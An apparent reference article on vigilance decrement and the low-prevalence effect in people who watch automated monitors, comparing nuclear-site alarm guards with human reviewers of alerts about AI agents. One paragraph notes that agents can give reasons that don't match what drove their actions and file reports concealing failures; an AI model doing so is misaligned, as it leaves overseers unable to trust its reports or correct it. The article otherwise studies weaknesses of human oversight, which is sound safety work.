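# Vigilance and inattentiveness in human oversight of automated monitoring systems

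## What people do when they watch an automated monitor

In human oversight of automated monitoring, a machine monitors a site, an industrial process or another machine, and a person watches what the machine reports. Nuclear sites, chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals have relied on it for decades. AI companies now use it too, employing people to review what their AI agents do, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. A watcher is a person whose job is to notice and act on what an automated monitor shows, and a monitoring console is the screen or workstation where the watcher sees it.

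People who watch an automated monitor sometimes fail to attend to their task. This inattentiveness includes being asleep, being distracted, and deciding on an item without examining it. The vigilance decrement is a narrower term for the drop in detection, or the slowing of responses, as a watch goes on.

### Two watchers

A guard at a nuclear site sits in the alarm station, which receives camera images and alarms from sensors along the fence. The company licensed to run the site divides the fence into zones so that each alarm points to one short stretch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), a guide for American sites, recommends zones of no more than 100 metres and a design goal of at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. A two-kilometre fence divided into 100-metre zones has 20 of them, so a system that just met the goal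 would send the guard 40 harmless alarms a day, or one every 36 minutes on average. Real rates vary a great deal with weather, wildlife and the type of sensor, and the Commission advises licensees to collect a year of data on a new system before setting their own figures.

When an alarm comes in, the guard has to find out what set it off. A camera picture of the zone helps, but the cause may have left the picture by the time the guard looks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 draft revision of *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* therefore accepts recorders that hold the images from just before, during and after the alarm. Intruders can also deliberately make the cause harder to identify. The Commission's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* lists speed, camouflage, shadows and "alarm stacking", in which the intruder sets off many alarms in a short time.

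The U.S. Department of Energy's *Analysis and Evaluation of the Operability and Reliability of the Intrusion Detection* (2016), a standard for the department's own sites rather than for licensed power plants, sets out step by step how a guard classifies an alarm. If the guard finds a real or attempted intrusion, they record a true alarm and start the response. An alarm caused by a repair or a planned test is an authorized alarm. If the sensor worked properly but reacted to an animal or a storm, the alarm is a nuisance alarm. An unexplained alarm stays unresolved during the investigation and becomes a false alarm if no cause is found.

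Analysts who apply the standard score each alarm station from one to five on several scales. An average acknowledgement time of 20 seconds or less scores five, and more than 60 seconds scores one. Extra duties lower the station's score, because guards in a central room tend to take on tasks such as radio traffic, access control, and handing out equipment. In an hour, a guard may therefore handle one or two alarms, do several unrelated tasks, and spend many minutes watching camera pictures in which nothing moves.

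The other watcher reviews alerts about AI agents. An alert is an item that an automated monitor passes to a person for a decision, so the guard's alarms are alerts too. The alerts about agents come from an AI monitor, a program that reads what the agents do and is often itself an AI model. If the monitor flags an agent for deleting files outside the folder it was working in, the reviewer opens the record and decides whether to dismiss the alert, pass it to a colleague or stop the agent. If 30 alerts arrived each hour, the reviewer would have an average of two minutes for each decision.

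Two minutes may not be enough time to review an agent's records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says an overseer has to follow an agent's written reasoning, tool choices, plans, exchanges with other modules and the content it produces. The paper is mainly about users who approve their own agents' actions, but a dedicated reviewer faces the same kind of records. The reviewer can't safely rely on the agent's own account instead, because agents can give reasons that don't match what drove their actions, or file reports that conceal failures. The reviewer therefore has a great deal to read, and also has many more alerts than the guard, who gets only a few, each with a short video.

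### Three tasks and three ways to lapse

Both jobs mix three tasks. The first is watching a live feed, where the watcher has to notice events without being prompted. The second is deciding on alerts, where the watcher judges a moment the machine has already flagged. The third is sampling past records, where the watcher reviews a selection of finished events, including ones that raised no alert, for problems that everyone missed at the time.

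A person watching a live feed can miss an event when their mind wanders, and nobody learns of it unless someone replays the recording. A person who reviews only alerts cannot catch anything the monitor failed to flag. Reviewing a random sample does test the monitor, but the sample may contain nothing bad for even an attentive reviewer to find. If 10,000 agent sessions include five bad ones and a reviewer reads 200 at random, the chance that the sample contains any of the bad ones is about 10%. Sampling also finds bad actions too late to stop them. Mitchell and colleagues argue for assessing an agent while it is running, because its mistakes can be serious or irreversible, but they concede that following an agent in real time is often more work than people can keep up with.

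Inattentiveness also comes in three forms, which differ in how much an outsider can see. A watcher who is asleep or absent leaves the plainest signs, such as closed eyes, an empty chair, an unanswered radio call or an unacknowledged alarm. A supervisor who walks in can see the problem at once. The console's records are less help on a quiet night, because they can't show a missed alarm if none went off.

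A watcher who is awake but not looking may be reading, talking or using a phone. The signs are looking away and acknowledging alerts slowly. An audible alarm will usually make the watcher look back, so this lapse may delay the response to an alert by only a few seconds, but a watcher monitoring a live feed may miss the whole event. Managers have long tried to prevent this lapse by making operators keep a log. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also mentioned a proposal to have a computer follow operators' eye movements and check that they scan their instruments properly. This would be better evidence than a log, but it would show only where the operators' eyes point.

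Inattention is hardest to see when a watcher looks at each item but decides without examining it, because the person still faces the screen and clears the queue. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "approval fatigue" in users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests for permission. They also cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

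Evidence of this third lapse comes mostly from decision records. Some reviewers decide faster than anyone could read the material, some never open the attached files, and some give the same verdict a hundred times in a row. None of this is conclusive, since an experienced guard can correctly dismiss an alarm caused by a bird in two seconds. Speed targets make the problem worse. A guard who acknowledges every alarm by reflex would earn the top score on the Department of Energy's scale for acknowledgement time. The standard partly compensates by separately scoring pass/fail performance tests, which someone other than the trainers should run.

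A more direct check is a seeded test, in which someone places a known problem among ordinary items to see whether the watcher catches it. Attentive people also miss some of these problems, so a single miss is weak evidence of inattention.

### Measuring how well a watcher detects problems

Signal detection theory, the standard framework in psychology for such judgements, classifies them by whether the item is a real problem and whether the watcher calls it one. A hit is a real problem that the watcher calls a problem. A miss is a real problem that the watcher does not call a problem. A false alarm is a harmless item that the watcher calls a problem. It is the person's error, unlike the Department of Energy's "false alarm", which comes from a sensor. The hit rate is the share of real problems that the watcher catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the watcher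 calls problems. Prevalence is the share of all items seen that are real problems.

The theory supposes that every item gives the watcher some strength of evidence. Harmless items scatter around a low value in a bell curve, and real problems scatter around a higher one, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, and measures how well the watcher can tell problems from harmless items. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the watcher demands before calling something a problem. It is zero at the midpoint between the curves and rises as the watcher demands more. Both follow from the two rates:

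d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Solving the two equations for the rates gives z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c and z(false alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c. A watcher with d' = 2 and c = 0 therefore has z values of 1 and −1, or 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If sensitivity falls to 1.5 and the criterion stays at 0, the z values become 0.75 and −0.75, or 77% hits and 23% false alarms.

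The hit rate alone is not enough to identify what went wrong. A watcher whose sensitivity is still 2 but who has become more reluctant to call a problem (c = 0.25) also catches 77%, but the false alarm rate drops to 11% instead of rising to 23%. The cause matters because a watcher who can no longer tell the items apart may need rest or a better display, while one who has grown reluctant may need different instructions.

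The table applies these numbers to 1,000 alerts, of which 10 (1%) are real problems. The last row adds a watcher who dismisses 98% of alerts without examining any.

| Watcher | d' | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Problems caught (of 10) | Harmless items called problems (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 157 |
| Less sensitive | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 7.7 | 224 |
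| More reluctant | 2 | 0.25 | 77% | 11% | 7.7 | 105 |
| Examines nothing | 0 | 2.05 | 2% | 2% | 0.2 | 20 |

The watcher who examines nothing is right on 97% of the alerts and the attentive watcher on 84%, so an employer who only counted correct decisions would prefer the one who examines nothing. When real problems are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how willing a watcher is to say that nothing is wrong.

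Low prevalence also makes the hit rate hard to measure. A guard who sees no true alarm in a year has no hit rate for that year unless the employer seeds test problems. By the usual sample-size formula, an employer would need about 500 seeded problems before a drop in hit rate from 84% to 77%, and 500 after it, to have a four-in-five chance of confirming the drop. A few tests a month can expose someone who is asleep or who clears everything, but they are too few to confirm a modest drop in hit rate.

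### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper, which is mostly about process plants with some examples from aircraft, is the usual starting point for explaining why these jobs go badly. Bainbridge argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

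People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are watching. An automatic alarm can help, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm itself is broken, and operators will not check a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Checking is also difficult when a computer was given the task because it decides better and faster than a person. The person cannot verify each step in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

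Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over. Physical skills fade without use. Operators learn how the process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they can recall that knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring must act without that picture, when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

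Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's findings, and some parts are better supported than others. "Impossible" is too strong for the half-hour limit, since detection declines but does not stop. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) supports her and cites a review of occupational research that found performance falling within 5 to 15 minutes. But it also acknowledges researchers who hold that laboratory results do not always carry over to real work, and that experienced operators can partly compensate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) faults the field for treating variation in human performance as a liability when most of the field's own solutions depend on it. Bainbridge made a similar point when she observed that written procedures cannot cover every case, so employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them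 to fill in the gaps.

Different parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to the guard and the AI reviewer. The guard already has the automatic alarm she called for, but watches a quiet console and gets almost no practice at recognising an intruder. The reviewer has plenty to do, with 30 alerts an hour, and Bainbridge says that frequent alarms give an operator useful experience. However, the reviewer may lack experience of real problems. Her point about checking a superior computer applies only partly, because she had in mind decisions that someone can specify completely in advance. People often cannot specify in advance whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable, so a person may have good grounds to overrule the AI monitor.

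Sharpe and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that AI tools turn the active search for problems into passive oversight of a program's output, and that people will disengage further as the program becomes more reliable. They also argue that each member of a team may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure, though they acknowledge that there is very little direct research on this.

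The loss of skill may take longer to appear. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start will never acquire the knowledge needed to correct the agent. The first people to review coding agents had learned to program without them, but later reviewers may not have.

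## Laboratory experiments on long watches

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from experiments that Norman Mackworth ran for the Royal Air Force. During the Second World War, British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more often they missed the small blips on their screens. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, so the Air Force asked Mackworth to investigate.

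### The clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock face that had no numbers or marks. A black pointer moved 0.3 inches around the edge every second but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. The watcher's only task was to press a key after each double jump, according to Judi See's *Vigilance* (2014), a review of research relevant to guards at American nuclear sites. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports that the watch lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps in each half hour. Only about one movement in 150 was therefore a signal.

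Detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. Each half hour had 12 jumps, so the initial drop was roughly one more miss per person. Some later experiments produced larger drops. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that each used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

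Teichner, in a 1974 review cited by See, found that the decline in vigilance is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

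### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Mackworth's percentages could not show whether his watchers had become less sensitive or had started to demand more evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion). Researchers began applying signal detection theory to the question in 1963, and the early results conflicted. Broadbent and Gregory found that only the criterion changed, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By 1977 Swets, one of the theory's developers, had concluded that a stricter criterion was the usual result. Sensitivity fell in only some experiments, by about 20% when the drop was statistically significant.

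Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments offered an explanation for the disagreement. Klein and Feltmate describe the first, in which people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks. In the simultaneous tasks, each sound contained everything needed for the decision. The sounds were short bursts of noise, and the target was a burst with a tone hidden in it. In the successive tasks, listeners had to compare each sound with a remembered standard. Every sound was a tone, and the target was a slightly louder one. Parasuraman ran both kinds of task at 15 and at 30 sounds a minute, keeping the share of targets the same.

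Hits and false alarms both fell in all four versions, as they do when people become more reluctant to report a target. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the faster rate. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, Parasuraman again found that sensitivity fell only when people had to compare the lights with a remembered standard.

A guard watching a camera feed does something close to a successive task, since an intruder may crouch, crawl or stand and the guard has to compare the picture with a memory of how the fence normally looks. In making this point about sentries, See suggests giving them photographs of real and false intrusions for comparison.

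In 1995 See and three colleagues tested Parasuraman's conclusion on 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation in the scores. Sensitivity dropped in the vast majority of conditions, with a mean effect of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. These effects are larger than they would be on the more common scale, because the measure of random variation leaves out stable differences between people.

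Parasuraman's rule held for sensory tasks, such as judging brightness or loudness. When these tasks were successive, the predicted effect rose from near zero at five events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. With letters, digits or other symbols, faster events instead increased the loss in simultaneous tasks, to about 0.5, and slightly reduced it in successive ones. An AI reviewer works mostly with symbols, but 30 alerts an hour is a tenth of the slowest rate in this analysis, so we can't reliably estimate the reviewer's loss from these curves.

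Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may also be an artefact. Suppose a watcher's sensitivity stays at 4 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from 84% to 69%. The expected number of false alarms in 500 harmless items falls from 0.7 to 0.1, but an experimenter may well count none in either period. The only visible change is then the fall in the hit rate, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

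Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that low false alarm rates can produce a false loss of sensitivity, and that this problem affects many modern experiments. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and gave one group some tempting wrong answers, which were creatures without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers included all the words, but not when they compared only the targets with the tempting wrong answers. The criterion for responding became stricter in both analyses. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument in 2017, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the earlier literature. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false alarm rates can have this effect, but think it unwarranted to rule out a real loss of sensitivity in every kind of task.

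Sharpe and colleagues infer that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, because the effects in the occupational review they rely on often exceeded 0.70 in partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. This inference goes too far because partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources. In experiments that test the same people repeatedly, the omitted variation includes stable differences between those people.

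### Why detection falls

See counts a dozen major theories and considers resource theory the best supported. According to this theory, attention is a limited supply that a demanding watch uses up faster than the watcher can restore it. Harder tasks should therefore produce steeper declines, and the 1995 analysis found that they do. Researchers have also measured changes in brain blood flow that accompany the decline.

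A sharper test of whether attention runs out is to change the difficulty halfway through. If it does run out, people who had an easy first half should have more left for the second. Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl tried this in 1975 with a 40-minute watch and found the opposite. People who switched from slow to fast events detected fewer signals than people who had fast events throughout. The researchers thought the fast rate felt harder by contrast. But in 1993, Gluckman and colleagues found that people who moved from two monitoring tasks to one at first did worse than people who had done only one throughout, but caught up by the end, which looks more like depletion followed by recovery. See's 1992 experiment changed how visible the signals were and found no after-effect in either direction.

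Other researchers think watchers' minds wander because they have too little to do. If so, giving them more work should help, and sometimes it does. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which Adams and colleagues had people watch six to 36 sources for several hours. Detection declined little or not at all, although the watchers still missed many signals. But when Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal onward. The theory also doesn't explain why a faster stream of events usually makes the decline worse.

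If mind-wandering contributes to the decline, people should also sometimes miss obvious signals, which a watcher who has only lost some sensitivity should still catch. McCarley and Yamani tested this in 2021 by varying signal strength and comparing responses early and late in the watch. They found more complete lapses later on, but also lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a much larger dataset and found evidence for lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. Lapses are therefore part of the decline, though a missed obvious signal doesn't show whether the person was daydreaming or nearly asleep.

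A third group of theories attributes the decline to weakening control, in which the watcher still has enough attention but gradually stops directing it at the task. If so, briefly switching to something else should help even when it provides no real rest. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that brief, infrequent switches prevented the decline, and the effect of Mackworth's telephone call is consistent with this. Supporters of resource theory can reply that a conversation uses different mental resources and lets the visual ones recover. Sharpe and colleagues object that if better control reliably prevented the decline, decades of workplace research would show different results. Their objection is stronger against training people to control their attention than against the theory, since control could fail in ways that training cannot prevent.

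Alternatively, people may be able to keep watching but find it less and less worth the effort. If so, better incentives should restore detection. Research on feedback gives this some support, because See reports that false feedback can improve performance too. People who judged their own performance did as well as those who received accurate feedback, even though their judgements were often wrong, so the benefit must come largely from motivation. However, Mackworth's encouragement had no effect, and Sharpe and colleagues describe the effect of motivation as real but modest.

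None of these theories explains particularly well why the criterion becomes stricter. Craig proposed in 1978 that people begin by expecting too many signals and make fewer reports as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies found that people initially reported more signals than there were, and that the number of reports moved towards the number of signals as the watch went on. A watcher who is neither tired nor bored can therefore become less likely to report a problem after learning how rare signals are. Rest would do little to prevent this, and the effect should matter most when real problems are very rare.

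Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the results, and think several causes operate together in different proportions. The experiments support this view, but the mix of causes makes it hard to predict how well a particular watcher will do.

### Breaks, shorter watches and other remedies

Short breaks can reduce the decline in performance during a long watch. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins had people watch for Mackworth's double jumps and also press a button whenever a light flashed. Without breaks, they missed more jumps and responded more slowly to the lights as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. McCormack found in the same year that response times improved after an interruption at 40 minutes, and improved more when the interruption was longer. The breaks in Jenkins's experiment were too frequent to show how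 long the benefit of a single break lasts.

By Teichner's timing, a 30-minute limit on watches would come after most or all of the decline had happened. It would still keep people from spending another 90 minutes at the lower level, and each new watcher would start fresh. But an employer who wanted to avoid even half of the decline would need watches of less than 15 minutes.

The experiments that changed the task halfway through suggest that order matters when people rotate between tasks. People did worse after moving from slow to fast events and, for a while, after moving from two tasks to one. See concludes that the effects of such changes are hard to predict, and recommends that sentries experience these changes in training. A manager could not assume that moving someone from a quiet camera feed to a busy queue of alerts would by itself refresh them.

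A second watcher has a clearer benefit. In a 48-minute watch in 1964, Wiener found that two people detected more signals than one, but three were no better than two when they sat together. Three people working separately did better than three working as a team. Garcia and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011 with a 40-minute air traffic task, and pairs identified 25% more targets than individuals. The pairs worked in the same room but did not communicate, and recordings of their brain activity suggested a higher mental workload.

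Part of this gain comes from having two chances to raise an alarm. If two independent watchers each have 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and a report from either counts, together they have 97% hits and 29% false alarms. Their sensitivity rises from 2 to about 2.5, but their criterion loosens from 0 to about −0.7. With 1,000 alerts and 10 real problems, the pair would catch one or two more problems than a single watcher and wrongly flag about 130 more harmless items.

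Feedback during a watch improves detection and slows its decline. In a 40-minute simulation of air traffic control by Hitchcock and colleagues (1999), people who received feedback still got worse over time, but they detected more throughout. The benefit can disappear when the feedback stops, and people who received it continuously lose more than those who received it intermittently. Diaz and Hancock (2025) revisit feedback because automation is putting more people in monitoring jobs. When a monitoring job has few events, there is little to give feedback on unless someone adds seeded tests.

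Training is one way to address this problem. In 1969, Attwood and Wiener had people practise for three 50-minute sessions with a device that let them test themselves and ask for immediate feedback. In a later watch without the device, these people detected far more signals than those who had practised for the same time without it, and raised no more false alarms.

Sharpe and colleagues cite work in which the stimulants caffeine and modafinil also substantially reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. It remains unclear whether the drugs delay the decline or only make it shallower, which matters for a long shift. Caffeine also reduces the decline in jumping spiders, which suggests that part of the effect involves basic alertness rather than human boredom.

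Sleep loss impairs vigilance, and a simple reaction test can detect the effect. In the psychomotor vigilance task, which usually lasts up to ten minutes, a person presses a button each time a timer appears on a screen. Researchers conventionally count responses of 500 milliseconds or more as lapses. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects after a night of about four hours' sleep or none, even in three-minute versions of the task. An employer could therefore test watchers before a shift and send home those who do poorly. But the test measures how quickly someone reacts to an obvious event, so a person who passes may still miss a subtle one or approve alerts without reading them.

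A remedy also has to be practical for daily use. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies and identified 18 kinds of intervention. He judged sleep and breaks, things people ingest, meditation or mindfulness, and changes to the task to be the most sustainable, meaning that people could keep using them, not that they improve detection the most. Sharpe and colleagues are cautious about meditation because experienced meditators also get worse over time on objective tests.

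### Predicting lapses before they happen

Hit rates and response times reveal a lapse only after it has happened. In a dissertation, Prendez tries to predict lapses from context, such as how a person slept and what the room was like, and from sensors that record heart rate, skin temperature, the skin's electrical conductance, and eye movements.

Prendez used a reaction test and a task in which people read heart traces, followed by a driving simulator. In both the healthcare and driving studies, models predicted performance best when they combined context with sensor data. Sleep and the environment mattered in the healthcare tasks. In the driving study, the most important contextual factors were experience, workload and how easily the driver was distracted, and the main physiological sign was how much the driver looked at a virtual meeting on another screen. Models that tracked changes over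 time performed well on the longer healthcare tasks, while simpler linear models worked best for the moment when the driver had to take over from the car.

These differences would make it risky to transfer a model from one job to another without retesting it. An AI company would need data from its own reviewers, including a reliable record of when they failed to examine an item.

Prendez also tested two warnings in the driving simulator. Drivers responded significantly faster to an emergency-style warning than to a calmer one that announced a planned handover. Such a warning helps only when the system detects the problem.

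### Do laboratory tasks exaggerate the decline?

Mackworth's clock was an unusually dull task, and many later experiments resembled it, with plain displays, a single kind of faint signal and one button. At work, watchers talk, move around and take breaks, and they know why the job matters. Critics therefore suspect that much of the decline in performance comes from the boredom and loss of control that the experiments cause.

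See acknowledges the concern but argues that the results of more realistic studies have not departed significantly from the older ones. In 2012 Head and Helton replaced simple shapes with pictures of forests and cities and still found a decline. In 2013 Van Leeuwen and colleagues put 30 ships' officers in a realistic bridge simulator for eight days, on a schedule of four hours on and eight off. On a separate vigilance test, the officers reacted more slowly and lapsed more often at the end of each watch than at the beginning, but this is weaker evidence about how well they watched for ships. See counts a study of Canadian air defence operators as further support, but their detection declined only on the midnight shift, which partly supports the critics.

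Simulations of automated systems come closer to the work of people who use a machine's advice. In one, 131 university students supervised four drones for two hours. The computer did most of the routine work, and something needed the student's attention about twice a minute. One task was to count green diamonds in a picture. A harder one was to check whether the computer had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked very similar to friendly ones. The student could accept the computer's recommendation or change it. The recommendations were 60% accurate for one group and 86.7% for the other.

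Accuracy on the tank task fell over the two hours, especially in the group with the less accurate computer. The decline can therefore appear in a job with several tasks and regular decisions, although only the harder task suffered. In an earlier drone simulation, the decline was eliminated when people could destroy the threats they detected. The critics seem to be right that a more active job can protect people against the decline, but variety and automation do not guarantee this.

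The experimenters had also predicted that tired students would save effort by accepting more of the computer's recommendations, but on the tank task they accepted fewer as time went on. This counts against the idea that people do less as a dull task demands more effort, although the students may also have learned not to trust the computer. Even the better version was wrong about once in every seven or eight recommendations, so they had plenty of chances to notice its mistakes.

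## Experiments with rare targets and reliable automation

Craig proposed that watchers report signals less often once they learn how rare they are. This explanation does not depend on a long watch, so it should also apply to people who examine a series of still images at their own pace, as radiologists and airport screeners do. Since 2005, psychologists have tested whether rarity alone makes such people miss targets.

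### Missing what is rarely there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to the laboratory's later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, false alarms fell as misses rose, a sign that people were using a stricter criterion for reporting a tool.

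In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an object a target and give up sooner on pictures where they have found nothing. Sensitivity did not change with prevalence.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%). The criterion for reporting a target was stricter at low prevalence by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the difference in sensitivity was small and not statistically significant. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the experiments tested prevalence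 below 1%, where much real screening takes place.

People who learned after every picture whether they had been right shifted their criterion by about one standard deviation more than people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation of "nothing there" teaches people how rare the targets are. Without feedback, people who sort ambiguous items one at a time can even shift the other way, calling more of them problems as clear cases become rare. An AI reviewer who seldom learns whether a dismissal was correct may therefore shift less than people in many of these experiments.

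Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that they missed 12% of the cancers in that session, while the clinic's readers had missed 30% of the same cancers. The radiologists in the session also knew they were in a study, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that these screeners also miss rare targets.

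A particular kind of problem can be rare even when problems in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference.

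*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers had 60 people each search more than 1,400 displays for a T among Ls. One group saw a T in 10% of displays and the other in 50%. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, target prevalence explained little more in most of their analyses.

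Dewis and colleagues still think prevalence has some direct effect, because several competing statistical models fitted about equally well. Their account also has trouble explaining why low prevalence went with clearly more mind wandering only on displays that contained a T. Bored people can't know which display will contain one, so boredom should have appeared on the other displays too. Finding or missing the T may have influenced what people said about their thoughts.

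### When missing problems is the best strategy

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare problems if the watcher's aim is to make as few errors as possible. In the signal detection model, suppose an item gives evidence x, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. A real problem is e^(d'x) times as likely as a harmless item to produce that evidence. Before the watcher looks, the odds of a real problem are p to 1 − p, where p is the prevalence. Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking:

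odds of a real problem = e^(d'x) × p/(1 − p)

To minimise total errors, the watcher should call a problem only when these odds exceed 1. Solving for x gives the criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

At 50% prevalence the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion is neutral. At 2% prevalence, (1 − p)/p is 49 and its logarithm is about 3.9. A watcher with d' = 2 should set c at about 1.95. The hit rate is the share of the bell curve below 1 − 1.95 = −0.95, or about 17%.

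This treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If they are not, the formula becomes:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)] / d'

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel, so the criterion c returns to 0 and the hit rate to 84%. The table shows the results for 1,000 items, 20 of which are real problems.

| Watcher's aim | c | Problems caught (of 20) | Harmless items called problems (of 980) | Total errors |
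|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 1.95 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Lowest cost, if a miss costs 49 times a false alarm | 0 | 16.8 | 155 | 159 |
| Dismiss everything | – | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The watcher who makes the fewest errors does barely better than one who dismisses everything. Incentives can therefore lead a watcher to miss most of the real problems without being tired or bored. If a supervisor complains whenever a watcher stops a harmless AI agent, but rarely finds out when the watcher dismisses a harmful one, the watcher has good reason to demand a lot of evidence before stopping an agent, and shorter shifts would not change that.

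People only partly follow the formula. If the participants in the 2005 experiment had a neutral criterion at 50% prevalence, where they caught 93% of the tools, their d' was about 3. At 1% prevalence, they would then have minimised errors by catching only 47% of the tools, but they caught 70%. They may have been slow to adjust, or they may have considered a miss worse than a false alarm.

Experiments confirm that rewards and feedback shift watchers' criteria for reporting a target. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* finds that rewards reduce the effect of low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which Kunar and colleagues gave participants exaggerated feedback about their misses. The participants became too willing to report cancer, which reversed the usual effect. An employer can therefore overcorrect for low prevalence.

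Better evidence also helps watchers catch rare problems. At 2% prevalence, a watcher who minimises errors catches 17% of problems if their sensitivity (d') is 2, and 58% if it is 3. A reviewer who can open the files an agent changed, as well as read its summary, may catch more problems even if incentives stay the same.

### Remedies for the prevalence effect

Some misses are slips. In easy searches, people get used to pressing "absent" and press it too fast, and letting them correct their answer removes these errors. Chen and Howe note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that this does not work in harder searches.

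In 2007 Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including pairing searchers, forcing slower answers and adding targets that appeared more often. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of pictures in which targets were common increased the detection of rare targets. People in that experiment searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2% of which contained weapons. The search was interrupted by ten bursts of 40 extra bags. Half of the extra bags contained weapons, and people received feedback after each one. They then missed weapons no more often among the ordinary bags than in the bursts.

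The bursts raised false alarms as well as hits, so sensitivity stayed about the same. The bursts also added 40% to the number of bags, and Chen and Howe say that their benefit wears off within a few dozen searches. In two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who examine cervical cells, bursts also improved sensitivity.

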